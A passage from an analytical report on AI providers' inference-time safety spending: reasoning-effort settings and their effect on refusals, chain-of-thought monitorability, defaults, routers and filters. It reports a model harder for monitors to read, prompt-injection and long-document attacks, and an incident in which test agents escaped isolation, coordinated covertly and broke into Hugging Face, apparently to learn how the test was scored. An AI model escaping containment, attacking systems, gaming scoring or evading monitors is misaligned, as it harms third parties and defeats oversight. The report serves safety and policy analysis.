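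Fu and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of the larger gpt-oss-120b. The percentages below are safe responses.

| Effort | Average across text lengths | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27.0% | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 64.6% | 91% | 40% |
| High | 80.4% | 92% | 63% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium increased the average share of safe responses by 37.6 percentage points. Raising it from medium to high added another 15.8 points but more than doubled the length of the reasoning. The low-effort average is slightly lower than the results by text length allow. The benchmark has three text lengths, and with 72% at one and 12% at another, the average would be at least 28% even if no response at the third were safe. The averages may include extra lengths or contain an error, but the share of safe responses also rises with effort at each length.

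Returns from extra reasoning diminish more slowly on harder tasks. With no added text, medium effort was nearly as good as high. At 64,000 tokens, going from medium to high still gained 23 points, almost as much as the 28 gained from low to medium. A provider that chose its effort level using short test prompts could easily conclude that anything above medium was a waste, then deploy the model on long documents, where higher effort still helps.

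The same team read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to see what went wrong at low effort when the pieces were spread through 16,000 tokens of text.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Failed to recognise the harm | Gave a warning but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

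At low effort, the model wrote about 50 words of reasoning, in which it had to find the pieces, combine them and consider whether to refuse. It usually combined the pieces but then answered without recognising the harm. More reasoning greatly reduced this failure, but had less effect when the model saw a problem and complied anyway. The share of safe responses rose by about 32 percentage points per thousand characters of extra reasoning between low and medium effort, and by about 8 between medium and high.

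Low effort saves little money in a case like this. Dropping from medium to low effort uses roughly 400 fewer tokens, assuming about four characters per token. At the prices of GPT-6.2 Sol, used here only for illustration, those tokens cost 0.4 cents, while reading the 16,000-token text costs 3.2 cents. The customer would save about 11% of the bill, excluding the cost of the answer, and the share of unsafe responses would rise from 40% to 93%.

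The experiment's automatic judge counted a response as unsafe only if it fully achieved the harmful aim, so partial help passed as safe. The comparison of effort levels covers only OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. It also doesn't show how many harmless requests the models refused at each level, and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Does the decision come before the reasoning?

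In June 2026, the Princeton researchers Ri, Panigrahi and Arora questioned in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* whether models use their reasoning to decide about safety at all. They studied four open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They trained a probe, similar in principle to the one in Anthropic's classifiers, to predict from the activations at the first token of reasoning whether the model would eventually refuse.

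The probe predicted whether the model would refuse or answer with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on refusals and on answers, so a probe can't score well by always predicting the more common outcome. A similar probe that used only the first word performed close to chance. The information was therefore in the model's internal state and appeared mostly as the model finished reading the prompt.

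A good prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless, since a doctor can often guess a diagnosis before the tests come back. The team therefore stopped the reasoning at various points and generated eight final answers from each. If a share q of those answers were refusals, they calculated:

variation = 4q(1 − q)

The result is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. Models sometimes swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

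Turning reasoning off left the majority decision unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning changed the decision, it never made a model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the models complied more often with both kinds of request when they reasoned, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Adding safety reminders to the reasoning had similar side effects. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, a short reminder at the start cut compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21.2% to 49.1%.

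This seems to conflict with the results of Fu and colleagues, especially as both teams tested gpt-oss-20b. One likely explanation is that Ri and colleagues used ordinary prompts, in which a model can often recognize the harm as soon as it has read the request. In the long-document test, the model has to do some work before the harm becomes apparent. That would also explain why Wu and colleagues found no benefit on openly harmful requests.

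The two teams also measured different cuts. In the long-document test, a fifth of the reasoning at high effort would be about 780 characters, two and a half times the length of all the reasoning at low effort. A model that settles on a decision early in long reasoning might not reach the correct one when its reasoning is very short.

Part of the disagreement may be real, however. If reasoning makes gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not, some of its improvement on the long documents could come from general caution instead of better judgement. Counting its refusals on the harmless versions of the same documents at each effort level would settle this. The four models Ri and colleagues studied are also all moderate in size, so larger commercial models may make better use of their reasoning.

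For a provider, the combined evidence favours varying reasoning effort by task. Low effort probably reduces safety only slightly on short, plain requests, but it can reduce safety a great deal on long documents and other inputs that an attacker can partly control. However, the provider has to tell these cases apart before the model has done the reasoning that would reveal the difference.

### The monitorability tax

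Reasoning can improve safety even when it doesn't change what the model does, because a monitor can read it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of monitorability in 24 environments. In some, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps a model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

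OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only its actions and answers, and they did better when the model had reasoned for longer. Cutting reasoning effort can therefore weaken two safeguards, because the model deliberates less and the monitor has less reasoning to read. Giving the monitor more compute for its own reasoning helps, but less so if it can't read the model's reasoning.

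Model size also matters, because a larger model does more computing for each token and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI pretrained a series of models with amounts of compute that differed by up to a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. It ran each model at many effort levels and compared the monitorability of models that did equally well on standard tests.

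A small model at high reasoning effort could match a large model at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing in total. OpenAI calls this extra computing the monitorability tax. It also uses the term for a small loss of capability, because using the extra computing for more reasoning by the large model would have given slightly better results.

Since the computing per token grows with the size of the model, the tax in computing is about:

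tax = (small model's size × its tokens) / (large model's size × its tokens) − 1

Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters solves a task in 500 tokens, and one with 40 billion parameters needs 8,000 (both token counts are invented). The smaller model then uses 60% more computing. It also writes 16 times as many tokens, so even if it writes five times as fast, the user waits more than three times as long. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time, which could well be the bigger obstacle in a product that competes on speed. A provider under price pressure has no commercial reason to accept the extra computing and delay unless a customer or regulator cares about monitorability.

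The experiment is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one in the middle of the series noticeably did not fit the pattern of the others. The capability tests also covered the same subjects as the training, so a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

It may be cheaper to ask the model about its work afterwards. OpenAI asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let the monitor read the reasoning the model produced in response. This improved monitorability most for models that had originally run at low effort. The reasoning was more revealing than the answer, so a company would have to generate and read both, but it would pay for them only in cases that needed a closer look. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

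*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., April 2026) published most of the tests and corrected a flaw in the scoring. The tests that change the prompt compare 30 responses with the change and 30 without. If the change has no real effect, chance will still make it look effective about half the time, and the scoring then penalizes the monitor for missing an effect that doesn't exist. The new method uses 18 responses of each kind to decide whether there is an effect and the other 12 to measure it. With this correction, an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be mostly noise.

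### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI now includes monitorability in the system cards it publishes with its leading models. Astra's card, published in September 2026, warned of a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's "across most output token lengths".

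Even when the two models write the same amount of reasoning, Astra is mostly harder to monitor than Sol, so the difference isn't only due to Astra writing less. Paying for more reasoning by raising Astra's effort would therefore probably not let a monitor learn as much from it as from Sol at the same length.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, citing the card, says OpenAI tested Astra under normal conditions and under conditions meant to encourage it to evade the monitor. Monitorability fell even in the standard tests, so encouragement to evade doesn't fully explain the drop. Forkast, a news site, reports that a measure of how well a model can control its own written reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to leave out what a monitor is looking for.

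OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI takes this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. On harder tasks, the model presumably still has to write out its reasoning. Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It may therefore misbehave less often but still be harder to catch when it does.

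The cause isn't settled. Forkast links the change to Astra's recurrent depth, a design also known as a looped Transformer, in which the model can run text through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This lets it do more work without writing anything. But Fortune (2026) reports that the safety experts it spoke to weren't necessarily blaming the design for Astra's own results. They were mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

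If a design of this kind gave the same capability with fewer written tokens, it would also reduce latency, and companies would have a competitive reason to adopt it. The monitorability tax would then be much larger than the one OpenAI described in 2025, because a company would have to give up a more efficient design instead of running a smaller model at higher reasoning effort.

### From test prompts to ordinary traffic

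Nearly all of these experiments use prompts that researchers chose because they were dangerous or difficult. How much harm a cut in reasoning would do in a real product depends on how common such prompts are. Suppose a service with 10 million requests a day receives 1,000 that resemble the long-document attacks. At gpt-oss-120b's average rates, cutting reasoning effort from medium to low would raise the number of unsafe responses from 354 to 730 a day. If only one such request arrived each day, the cut would save the same amount of computing but add only about one unsafe response every three days.

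Past traffic is also an imperfect guide to future attacks, because attackers look for weak points. If low reasoning effort makes a product easier to exploit, attackers may learn of it and attacks may increase. In products that let customers choose the effort, an attacker can select the lowest setting.

Other safeguards could make up for part of the loss. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, targets a weakness similar to the one Fu and colleagues found at low effort, though only for a few kinds of weapons. The effort experiments tested gpt-oss without such a system, so they don't show how often a harmful answer would have reached a user of a commercial product.

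There is less evidence about agents. Most of the effort tests end with a single answer, while an agent may take hundreds of actions and make a damaging mistake without any attacker. None of these experiments measured whether an agent deletes the wrong files more often at low effort. They also varied the reasoning effort of models that were already trained. To save money, a company could instead train its next model to reason more briefly. That model might learn to reason well in fewer words, or it might learn to skip safety considerations first.

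Providers could answer some of these questions with data they already have. They could replay a random sample of stored requests at several effort levels, in an environment where the agent's actions have no real effects, and compare the harmful responses and needless refusals. Rare harms would be hard to count this way. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a sample of a million would contain only about 100 dangerous requests, so the provider would need to add requests that its classifiers had flagged and then correct for their overrepresentation.

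## Reasoning-effort settings, fast modes and defaults in product documentation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers reduce how much a model reasons, and they describe this as trading quality for speed and lower cost. On most of their newest large models, customers can no longer turn reasoning off. Customers who don't choose a reasoning effort get the provider's default, usually medium or high.

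### The effort menus

The number of levels varies by company and model. OpenAI has seven (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), though a given model may accept only some of them. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five, from low to max, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes four, from minimal to high. The table shows a selection of models as of autumn 2026. Google's entries date from September, just before the company announced Gemini 4 Argon.

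| Model | Lowest setting | Default | Can a developer switch deliberation off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | none | medium | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | medium | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low | medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low | high | Partly: at high effort or below, it can respond without thinking first |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | medium | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low | high | No |
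| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal | minimal | Nearly: "minimal" means no thinking for most queries |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | medium | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | high | No |

Developers have been losing the option to turn reasoning off or set it to minimal. OpenAI still lets them set reasoning effort to "none" on GPT-5.6, but that setting returns an error on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Opus 5 allowed developers to disable thinking at high effort or below, while Opus 5.5 doesn't allow it at any effort level. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted the "minimal" setting, which Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash reject.

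This is some evidence against the idea that competition pushes deliberation towards zero. The reason may have little to do with safety, though, since a model trained to reason probably disappoints customers when it can't. The option remains mainly on older models and on small ones such as Haiku and Flash-Lite, which companies sell for cheap, high-volume work, where price competition is likely to be strongest.

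A model whose thinking can't be turned off may still skip it on some requests. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to think, and at low effort it skips thinking for simple tasks. This saves money, but Claude may also skip thinking on requests that only look simple.

### What a lower setting saves

OpenAI says reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, 300 reasoning tokens cost 1.2 cents and 30,000 cost $1.20. At a hypothetical speed of 100 tokens a second, the user would wait 3 seconds for 300 tokens and 5 minutes for 30,000.

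Reasoning can make up most of the output even for a small task. In one of Google's sample responses, to a short logic puzzle, the answer takes 171 tokens and the reasoning takes 297, so reasoning is 63% of the output the customer pays for. Google charges for the full reasoning, though the customer can see only a summary of it.

Effort levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any level. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as Anthropic warns developers about Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. A provider could therefore make a new model reason less at each level without renaming the levels.

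Developers can also cap the total length of a response, but this is a poor way to save money. At both OpenAI and Google, the cap covers the reasoning and the answer, so a model that reaches it while still reasoning may return nothing, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when first trying its reasoning models. Google recommends lowering the thinking level instead of setting a small cap.

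On Claude, the effort setting affects tool use and communication as well as reasoning. At lower levels, the model tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call and act without explaining its plan first. At higher levels, it may explain the plan before acting. A user who reads the plan may be able to stop a mistake before it happens, and a monitor may find several separate operations easier to judge than one long command that combines them. Lowering an agent's effort can therefore reduce human oversight as well as reasoning, even if the agent does the same work.

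### Quality against speed and cost

OpenAI associates lower effort with speed and lower token use, and higher effort with better answers. Google says low effort minimises latency and cost, and high effort maximises the depth of reasoning. Anthropic says that lower effort means "some reduction in capability". None of the three companies mentions refusals, jailbreaks or planted instructions in its descriptions of the levels.

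Anthropic's advice on Haiku 5.5 comes closest to a safety warning. Anthropic says that in long agent prompts at low effort, the model is more likely to skip a search, stop early or "skip a check". It presents this as a problem of task quality, but an agent that doesn't check which folder it is in before deleting files can delete the wrong ones.

The companies may have tested safety without mentioning it in their documentation. They may have compared the levels and found little difference, as one would expect for openly harmful requests, or they may rely on classifiers that work the same way at every level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes GPT-5.6's real-time checks and monitoring separately from the thinking levels and doesn't suggest that the checks get weaker when a user picks a faster level.

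The larger problem is how the companies advise customers to choose an effort level. Anthropic tells developers to use low and medium "liberally" on Claude Opus 5 wherever their own tests show that quality holds. This is sensible advice for controlling costs, but those tests can miss a loss of security. Suppose a developer tests an email assistant on 500 ordinary emails, none of which contains an instruction planted by an attacker. The score will show only whether the summaries are still good, and the assistant could become much easier to manipulate without any change in it.

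OpenAI's suggested uses raise the same concern. The company recommends low effort for tasks including customer support, where a chatbot reads messages from strangers. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, models with little room to reason were more likely to follow planted instructions. Those models were much smaller than OpenAI's current ones, so the effect may be weaker in a real product, but a developer would have to include such attacks in the test to find out.

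### "Answer now" and paid speed

Some products let users end the model's reasoning early. The Gemini app has an "Answer now" button that skips the rest of a long reasoning process, according to Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button*. An older button, "Skip", switched the user to a faster model, Gemini Fast, whereas "Answer now" keeps the same model. ChatGPT has also had an "Answer now" button that ends the model's thinking early, though OpenAI doesn't mention it in its current guide to ChatGPT's models.

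At a low effort setting, the model can plan a short piece of reasoning, but the button interrupts its reasoning without warning. Ri and colleagues found that models had mostly settled on refusing or answering after a fifth of their reasoning, so the interruption may rarely affect safety for ordinary prompts. The risk is greater when the model is still working through a long document, which is also when users are most likely to lose patience.

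Another way to reduce the wait is to start answering sooner. OpenAI advises developers to have the model write a short preamble before it reasons in depth, which gives the user something to read quickly without cutting the reasoning. ChatGPT's newer interface goes further and may begin a response while the model is still thinking, then add detail later. The user could then read the opening of an answer before the model has finished considering the request, much as a user can read output before a non-blocking check finishes. How much this matters depends on whether OpenAI holds back the opening for sensitive requests.

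In a paid fast mode, the provider generates tokens faster at a higher price. The amount of deliberation stays the same if the model and effort level do. Suppose Astra writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for 8 cents and a developer wants to halve the wait. A hypothetical fast mode with double the speed at double the price would raise the cost of the reasoning to 16 cents. Halving the reasoning at the standard speed would take about the same time and cost 4 cents. Customers who want to save money as well as time will therefore prefer the lower effort setting.

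If a non-blocking monitor takes a fixed time to raise an alarm, an agent that runs twice as fast can take up to twice as many actions before anyone stops it.

### Filters and safety models sold as components

A company that builds on someone else's model can also weaken the checks around it. For example, it can choose asynchronous filters on Bedrock or Azure, which let users see responses sooner but may briefly show them harmful content.

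Running a filter asynchronously doesn't reduce the computing it needs. A customer who pays by the amount of text checked could save money only by checking less, for example by leaving out the prompts or some categories of harm. This is more tempting when the main model is cheaper. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million tokens, filtering a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer would add 2.7% to the bill on GPT-6.2 Astra, 10.7% on GPT-6.2 Sol, and more than 100% on a model with a tenth of Sol's prices.

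OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has its own reasoning-effort setting, which developers can also turn down. In the earlier example of a reasoning classifier, the check used 300 tokens of reasoning about each exchange and had an overhead of 14%. Cutting the reasoning to 100 tokens would lower the overhead only to 11%, since most of the cost comes from reading the policy and the exchange, but it would cut the time spent writing the reasoning by two-thirds. Developers who run the safety model as a blocking check therefore have more reason to lower its effort for speed than for cost.

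A developer under pressure could lower the effort of the main model and the safety model at the same time. Each change might look minor in a test that holds the other fixed. But at low effort, both models may well miss the same harmful requests, and the combined loss would then be larger than the separate tests suggest.

### Users, developers and providers

Who lowers the reasoning effort affects who bears the risk and who can notice it. Users who lower it themselves at least know they did. ChatGPT's paying subscribers choose a level on a slider that starts at Instant, and their plan determines which higher levels they can use. Anthropic offers a similar selector in Claude's apps and tells users that low and medium "stretch your usage further", so subscribers have a reason to choose less reasoning even though they don't pay by the token.

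A user's choice can also outlast the task it was meant for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a version of ChatGPT's menu that saved the chosen thinking time and applied it to later questions. Someone who picked a quick setting to convert a recipe might still have it when asking about a drug interaction. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI later removed the quickest thinking option, Thinking Light, in June 2026. Instant remained available.

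Users usually can't tell when a developer weakens a safeguard. A patient who asks a clinic's chatbot a question doesn't know whether the model runs at low or high effort, or whether a filter checks its answer. The developer saves money, while the patient bears much of the risk. The developer could still lose customers or face legal claims after a serious mistake, but that gives it little incentive to keep the safeguard if nobody can trace the mistake to the setting.

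A provider that changes a default affects people who have made no choice at all. This has happened several times:

| Product | Earlier default | Later default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models for developers, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | medium | none |
| Google's Flash models, Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.5 | high | medium |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | high | medium |
| ChatGPT Plus, thinking time | Extended | Standard |

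The most drastic change came with GPT-5.1 and is recorded in Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. A developer who upgraded from GPT-5 without specifying an effort level went from medium reasoning to none. GPT-5.5 defaults to medium again. Anthropic has also changed the default effort in Claude Code.

Three of the four changes came with a new model, so deliberation may not have fallen as much as the labels suggest. For example, Anthropic rates Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. But that comparison is about performance, and a model can match its predecessor on coding tasks with less reasoning and still be easier to trick. The ChatGPT change is easier to interpret because Standard and Extended were options on the same menu. ChatGPT Plus subscribers who left the setting alone got less thinking time than Extended would have given them.

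Providers also reduce reasoning when a customer reaches a usage limit. On ChatGPT's $200 plan, subscribers who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance are automatically switched to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium setting. OpenAI publishes this rule, but a subscriber in the middle of a long task may not be thinking about it.

### Why defaults matter most

A default effort level applies to every request that doesn't specify one. The service in the earlier example receives 1,000 requests a day resembling the long-document attacks. If 80% of them specified no effort level (an invented share), lowering the default from medium to low would add about 300 unsafe responses a day at gpt-oss-120b's rates. If the default stayed at medium and users chose low for 5% of the 1,000 requests, that would add about 19.

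Product documentation lists the available options and explains what happens when a customer sets nothing, but it doesn't show how many customers change the setting or how much harm results when they do. Providers have the usage figures in their logs. OpenAI and Google also report the number of reasoning tokens for each request, so a developer who sends the same test prompts every week can detect when the model reasons less on those prompts, but not how the change affects other customers.

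Defaults also influence people who do look at the menu. Anthropic marks its recommended level as "Default" in Claude's apps, and OpenAI describes medium as the default for most workloads. A busy developer may reasonably take this to mean the provider has already weighed the risks. Anthropic does advise developers to set the level explicitly and retest when they change models, which protects those who follow the advice from a changed default.

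The commercial incentive to lower the default reasoning effort is strongest in subscription products. With a flat monthly fee, the provider's costs fall when its models reason less, but its revenue stays the same unless subscribers leave. Free users bring in no subscription revenue. OpenAI gives them GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. They can't choose the Medium or High thinking levels, but they can select "Think" for harder questions.

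Defaults matter less for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the lowest reasoning-effort setting available. Removing the "none" setting from the newest models limits attackers by raising that minimum. A higher default protects ordinary users, for example when their assistant opens a malicious document.

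## Cases in which companies cut or raised inference-time safety spending

Two of the best-documented cuts in how much models reason came from changes to default settings. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder and more sensitive questions to reasoning models. In spring 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code for about five weeks, then reversed the change after users complained. Many of OpenAI's users, by contrast, had complained about the automatic routing before OpenAI removed it. The clearest increase came after OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems.

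### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began routing each question to either a quick model or a reasoning model. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, according to Wired.

In September, OpenAI began using routing for safety as well. After users of the older model GPT-4o reacted strongly to the change, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave them an explanation, which Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces. Turley said that ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive or emotional topics when a conversation touched on them. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time.

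The cost of routing depends on how many messages the product sends to the more expensive model:

extra cost = share of messages routed × (cost of a routed answer / cost of an ordinary answer − 1)

Suppose a reasoning answer costs five times as much as a quick one and all users write equally often. If the 7% of free users who used reasoning did so for a tenth of their messages, the router would raise the cost of serving free users by 2.8%, or by 28% if they used it for every message. Safety routing probably accounted for little of this, because the rise to 7% came with the general router, before safety routing began.

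OpenAI may have worried more about losing users than about the cost of computing. Wired cited an unnamed source who said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. A likely reason is that reasoning models take longer to reply. But the source was talking about the router as a whole, and most of the questions the router slowed down had nothing to do with safety.

On December 11, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheap plan then available only in some regions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note, where OpenAI said the change was "To maximize choice". These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. The menu may be enough for someone with a hard maths problem, but a person in a mental health crisis is unlikely to stop and choose a more careful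 model.

### Did training replace the router?

OpenAI told Wired that it no longer needed the safety routing because GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. If so, OpenAI had replaced spending on every sensitive message with a one-time training expense.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 largely supports this. The company tested the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on difficult conversations and scored how often each avoided an unsafe response. On mental health, GPT-5.2 Instant did much better than GPT-5.1 Instant and beat both Thinking models. On self-harm, it was about level with GPT-5.1 Thinking, and on emotional reliance on the chatbot, it was well ahead of that model. It was slightly behind GPT-5.2 Thinking on both.

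The answer therefore depends on the comparison. A user whose messages had been going to GPT-5.1 Thinking was no worse off on these tests. OpenAI could also have kept the router and sent sensitive messages to the new Thinking model, which would have done slightly better on self-harm and emotional reliance but worse on mental health.

Training also has an advantage that the scores don't show, because a router protects only the conversations it recognises as sensitive. With invented figures, suppose the quick model responds safely to 88% of sensitive messages, the reasoning model to 95%, and the router recognises 70% of them:

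0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 88% = 92.9%

If better training raises the quick model's safety to 94%, the model alone is safer than the old system was with the router. Keeping the router would then raise safety by only 0.7 percentage points, to 94.7%, compared with 4.9 points before. A provider can therefore have a good reason to drop a runtime safeguard after improving its model, although in a service with millions of sensitive messages, a 0.7-point difference still affects many people.

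OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they can't show how the model behaves with a particular user over weeks of conversation. They also don't explain why OpenAI removed the switching only for Free and Go users. If GPT-5.2 Instant had made switching unnecessary for safety, it would have been unnecessary on more expensive plans too. OpenAI probably did replace most of the safety benefit with training, but the difference between plans suggests that cost also mattered, because free users bring in no subscription revenue.

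### Claude Code's five weeks at medium effort

Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium on March 4, 2026, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company had set the default to high when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, but some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic switched to medium because, in its tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks.

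Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the effort setting easier to change, but most users kept the medium default. This is rare evidence that defaults strongly affect what people use, even when the company draws attention to them. Anthropic, which called the original change "the wrong tradeoff", restored high effort as the default on April 7 and later set the default for Opus 4.7 one level higher.

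Many people suspected that Anthropic was actually short of computing capacity. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes outages, stricter usage limits at peak hours and annualised revenue that had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a few months. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, the company denies that computing constraints caused the change.

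Anthropic said it wanted to reduce latency and help users get more out of their usage limits, which exist because computing is expensive or scarce. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said users had complained that the model consumed too many tokens. A company with more demand than it can serve could face pressure to cut deliberation even without a price war, because it can use the computing it saves for other customers.

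The complaints also had more than one cause. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code went on deleting reasoning at every later turn. The agent kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Nolan quotes a Microsoft researcher who had found Claude Code careless even at maximum effort. The bug might explain this, but the lower default can't.

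On April 16, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. All three changes affected how much the agent reasoned, remembered or explained, and Anthropic initially missed the damage from two of them in its tests. The effects of a similar change could be even easier to miss in tests for rare safety failures.

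### When demand for quality protects safety

The public complaints were about bad code, forgetfulness and wasted tokens, but restoring the default also gave Claude more opportunity to notice dangerous instructions. Demand for quality can protect spending on reasoning when the same reasoning improves both quality and safety. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, found that Claude Code had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing sooner with less context. Cherny disputed part of the analysis, saying that Anthropic had hidden some of the reasoning, not reduced it. Still, an agent that reads the surrounding files first is more likely both to write working code and to notice that it is about to overwrite something important.

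The protection also depends on whether users can notice the loss and make the company care about it. Professional programmers run the code and soon find out whether it works. They also pay well and can move to a competitor. A free user who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may never learn that a slower model would have given a safer answer.

Even programmers' complaints help protect safety only when less reasoning makes their code worse. If a new model writes equally good code at medium effort, nobody will complain about the lower default. The model could still be less safe at medium effort, as gpt-oss-120b was in the long-document tests by Fu and colleagues.

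Monitors don't have this protection, because they don't improve the code. Suppose a monitor prevents one harmful action in every 10,000 sessions. Without it, a programmer who runs 500 sessions a year would encounter such an action about once every 20 years, too rarely to notice whether the monitor is there. But they would notice every false alarm and delay. The harm may also fall on someone who isn't a customer, such as a company that the agent attacks, and who therefore can't respond by cancelling a subscription.

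A monitor can help sell a product if it saves users work. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier spares users from approving each action, so removing it would bring back the approval prompts. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep some check, though not necessarily one that catches rare and serious harms.

### OpenAI's monitoring after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident that did not involve paying customers. In July 2026, while it was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, some of the agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in the company's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

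After an investigation, the research nonprofit METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13, but the company didn't work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and made it public. OpenAI's earlier monitoring fell far short of the 30-minute target for alerts that it later set.

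Constantin reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller jobs to try out the safeguards. OpenAI did this partly because of the attack and partly because of tests on August 7 of Astra, which had played no part in the attack. Astra's results were so strong that OpenAI couldn't rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework.

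The new monitoring started with the riskiest work, where it added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI aims to cover all workloads where a model is connected to tools. This will become more expensive as customers use more agents, even if OpenAI never tightens its rules. The plan leaves out ordinary conversations, in which a model without tools can still give dangerous advice.

This is a clear case of a company raising runtime spending, but it is weaker evidence about customer products than the amount might suggest. The monitoring first covered OpenAI's own training runs and tests. OpenAI has a reason to pay for that even if no customer would, because it protects the company from the consequences of its own agents' actions, including investigations and damage to its reputation. In September, OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra. This is better evidence that it will also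 pay for safeguards in a product, although only a few months have passed since then. OpenAI bears the cost itself, so it will have a reason to cut this spending once memories of the attack fade.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on November 30

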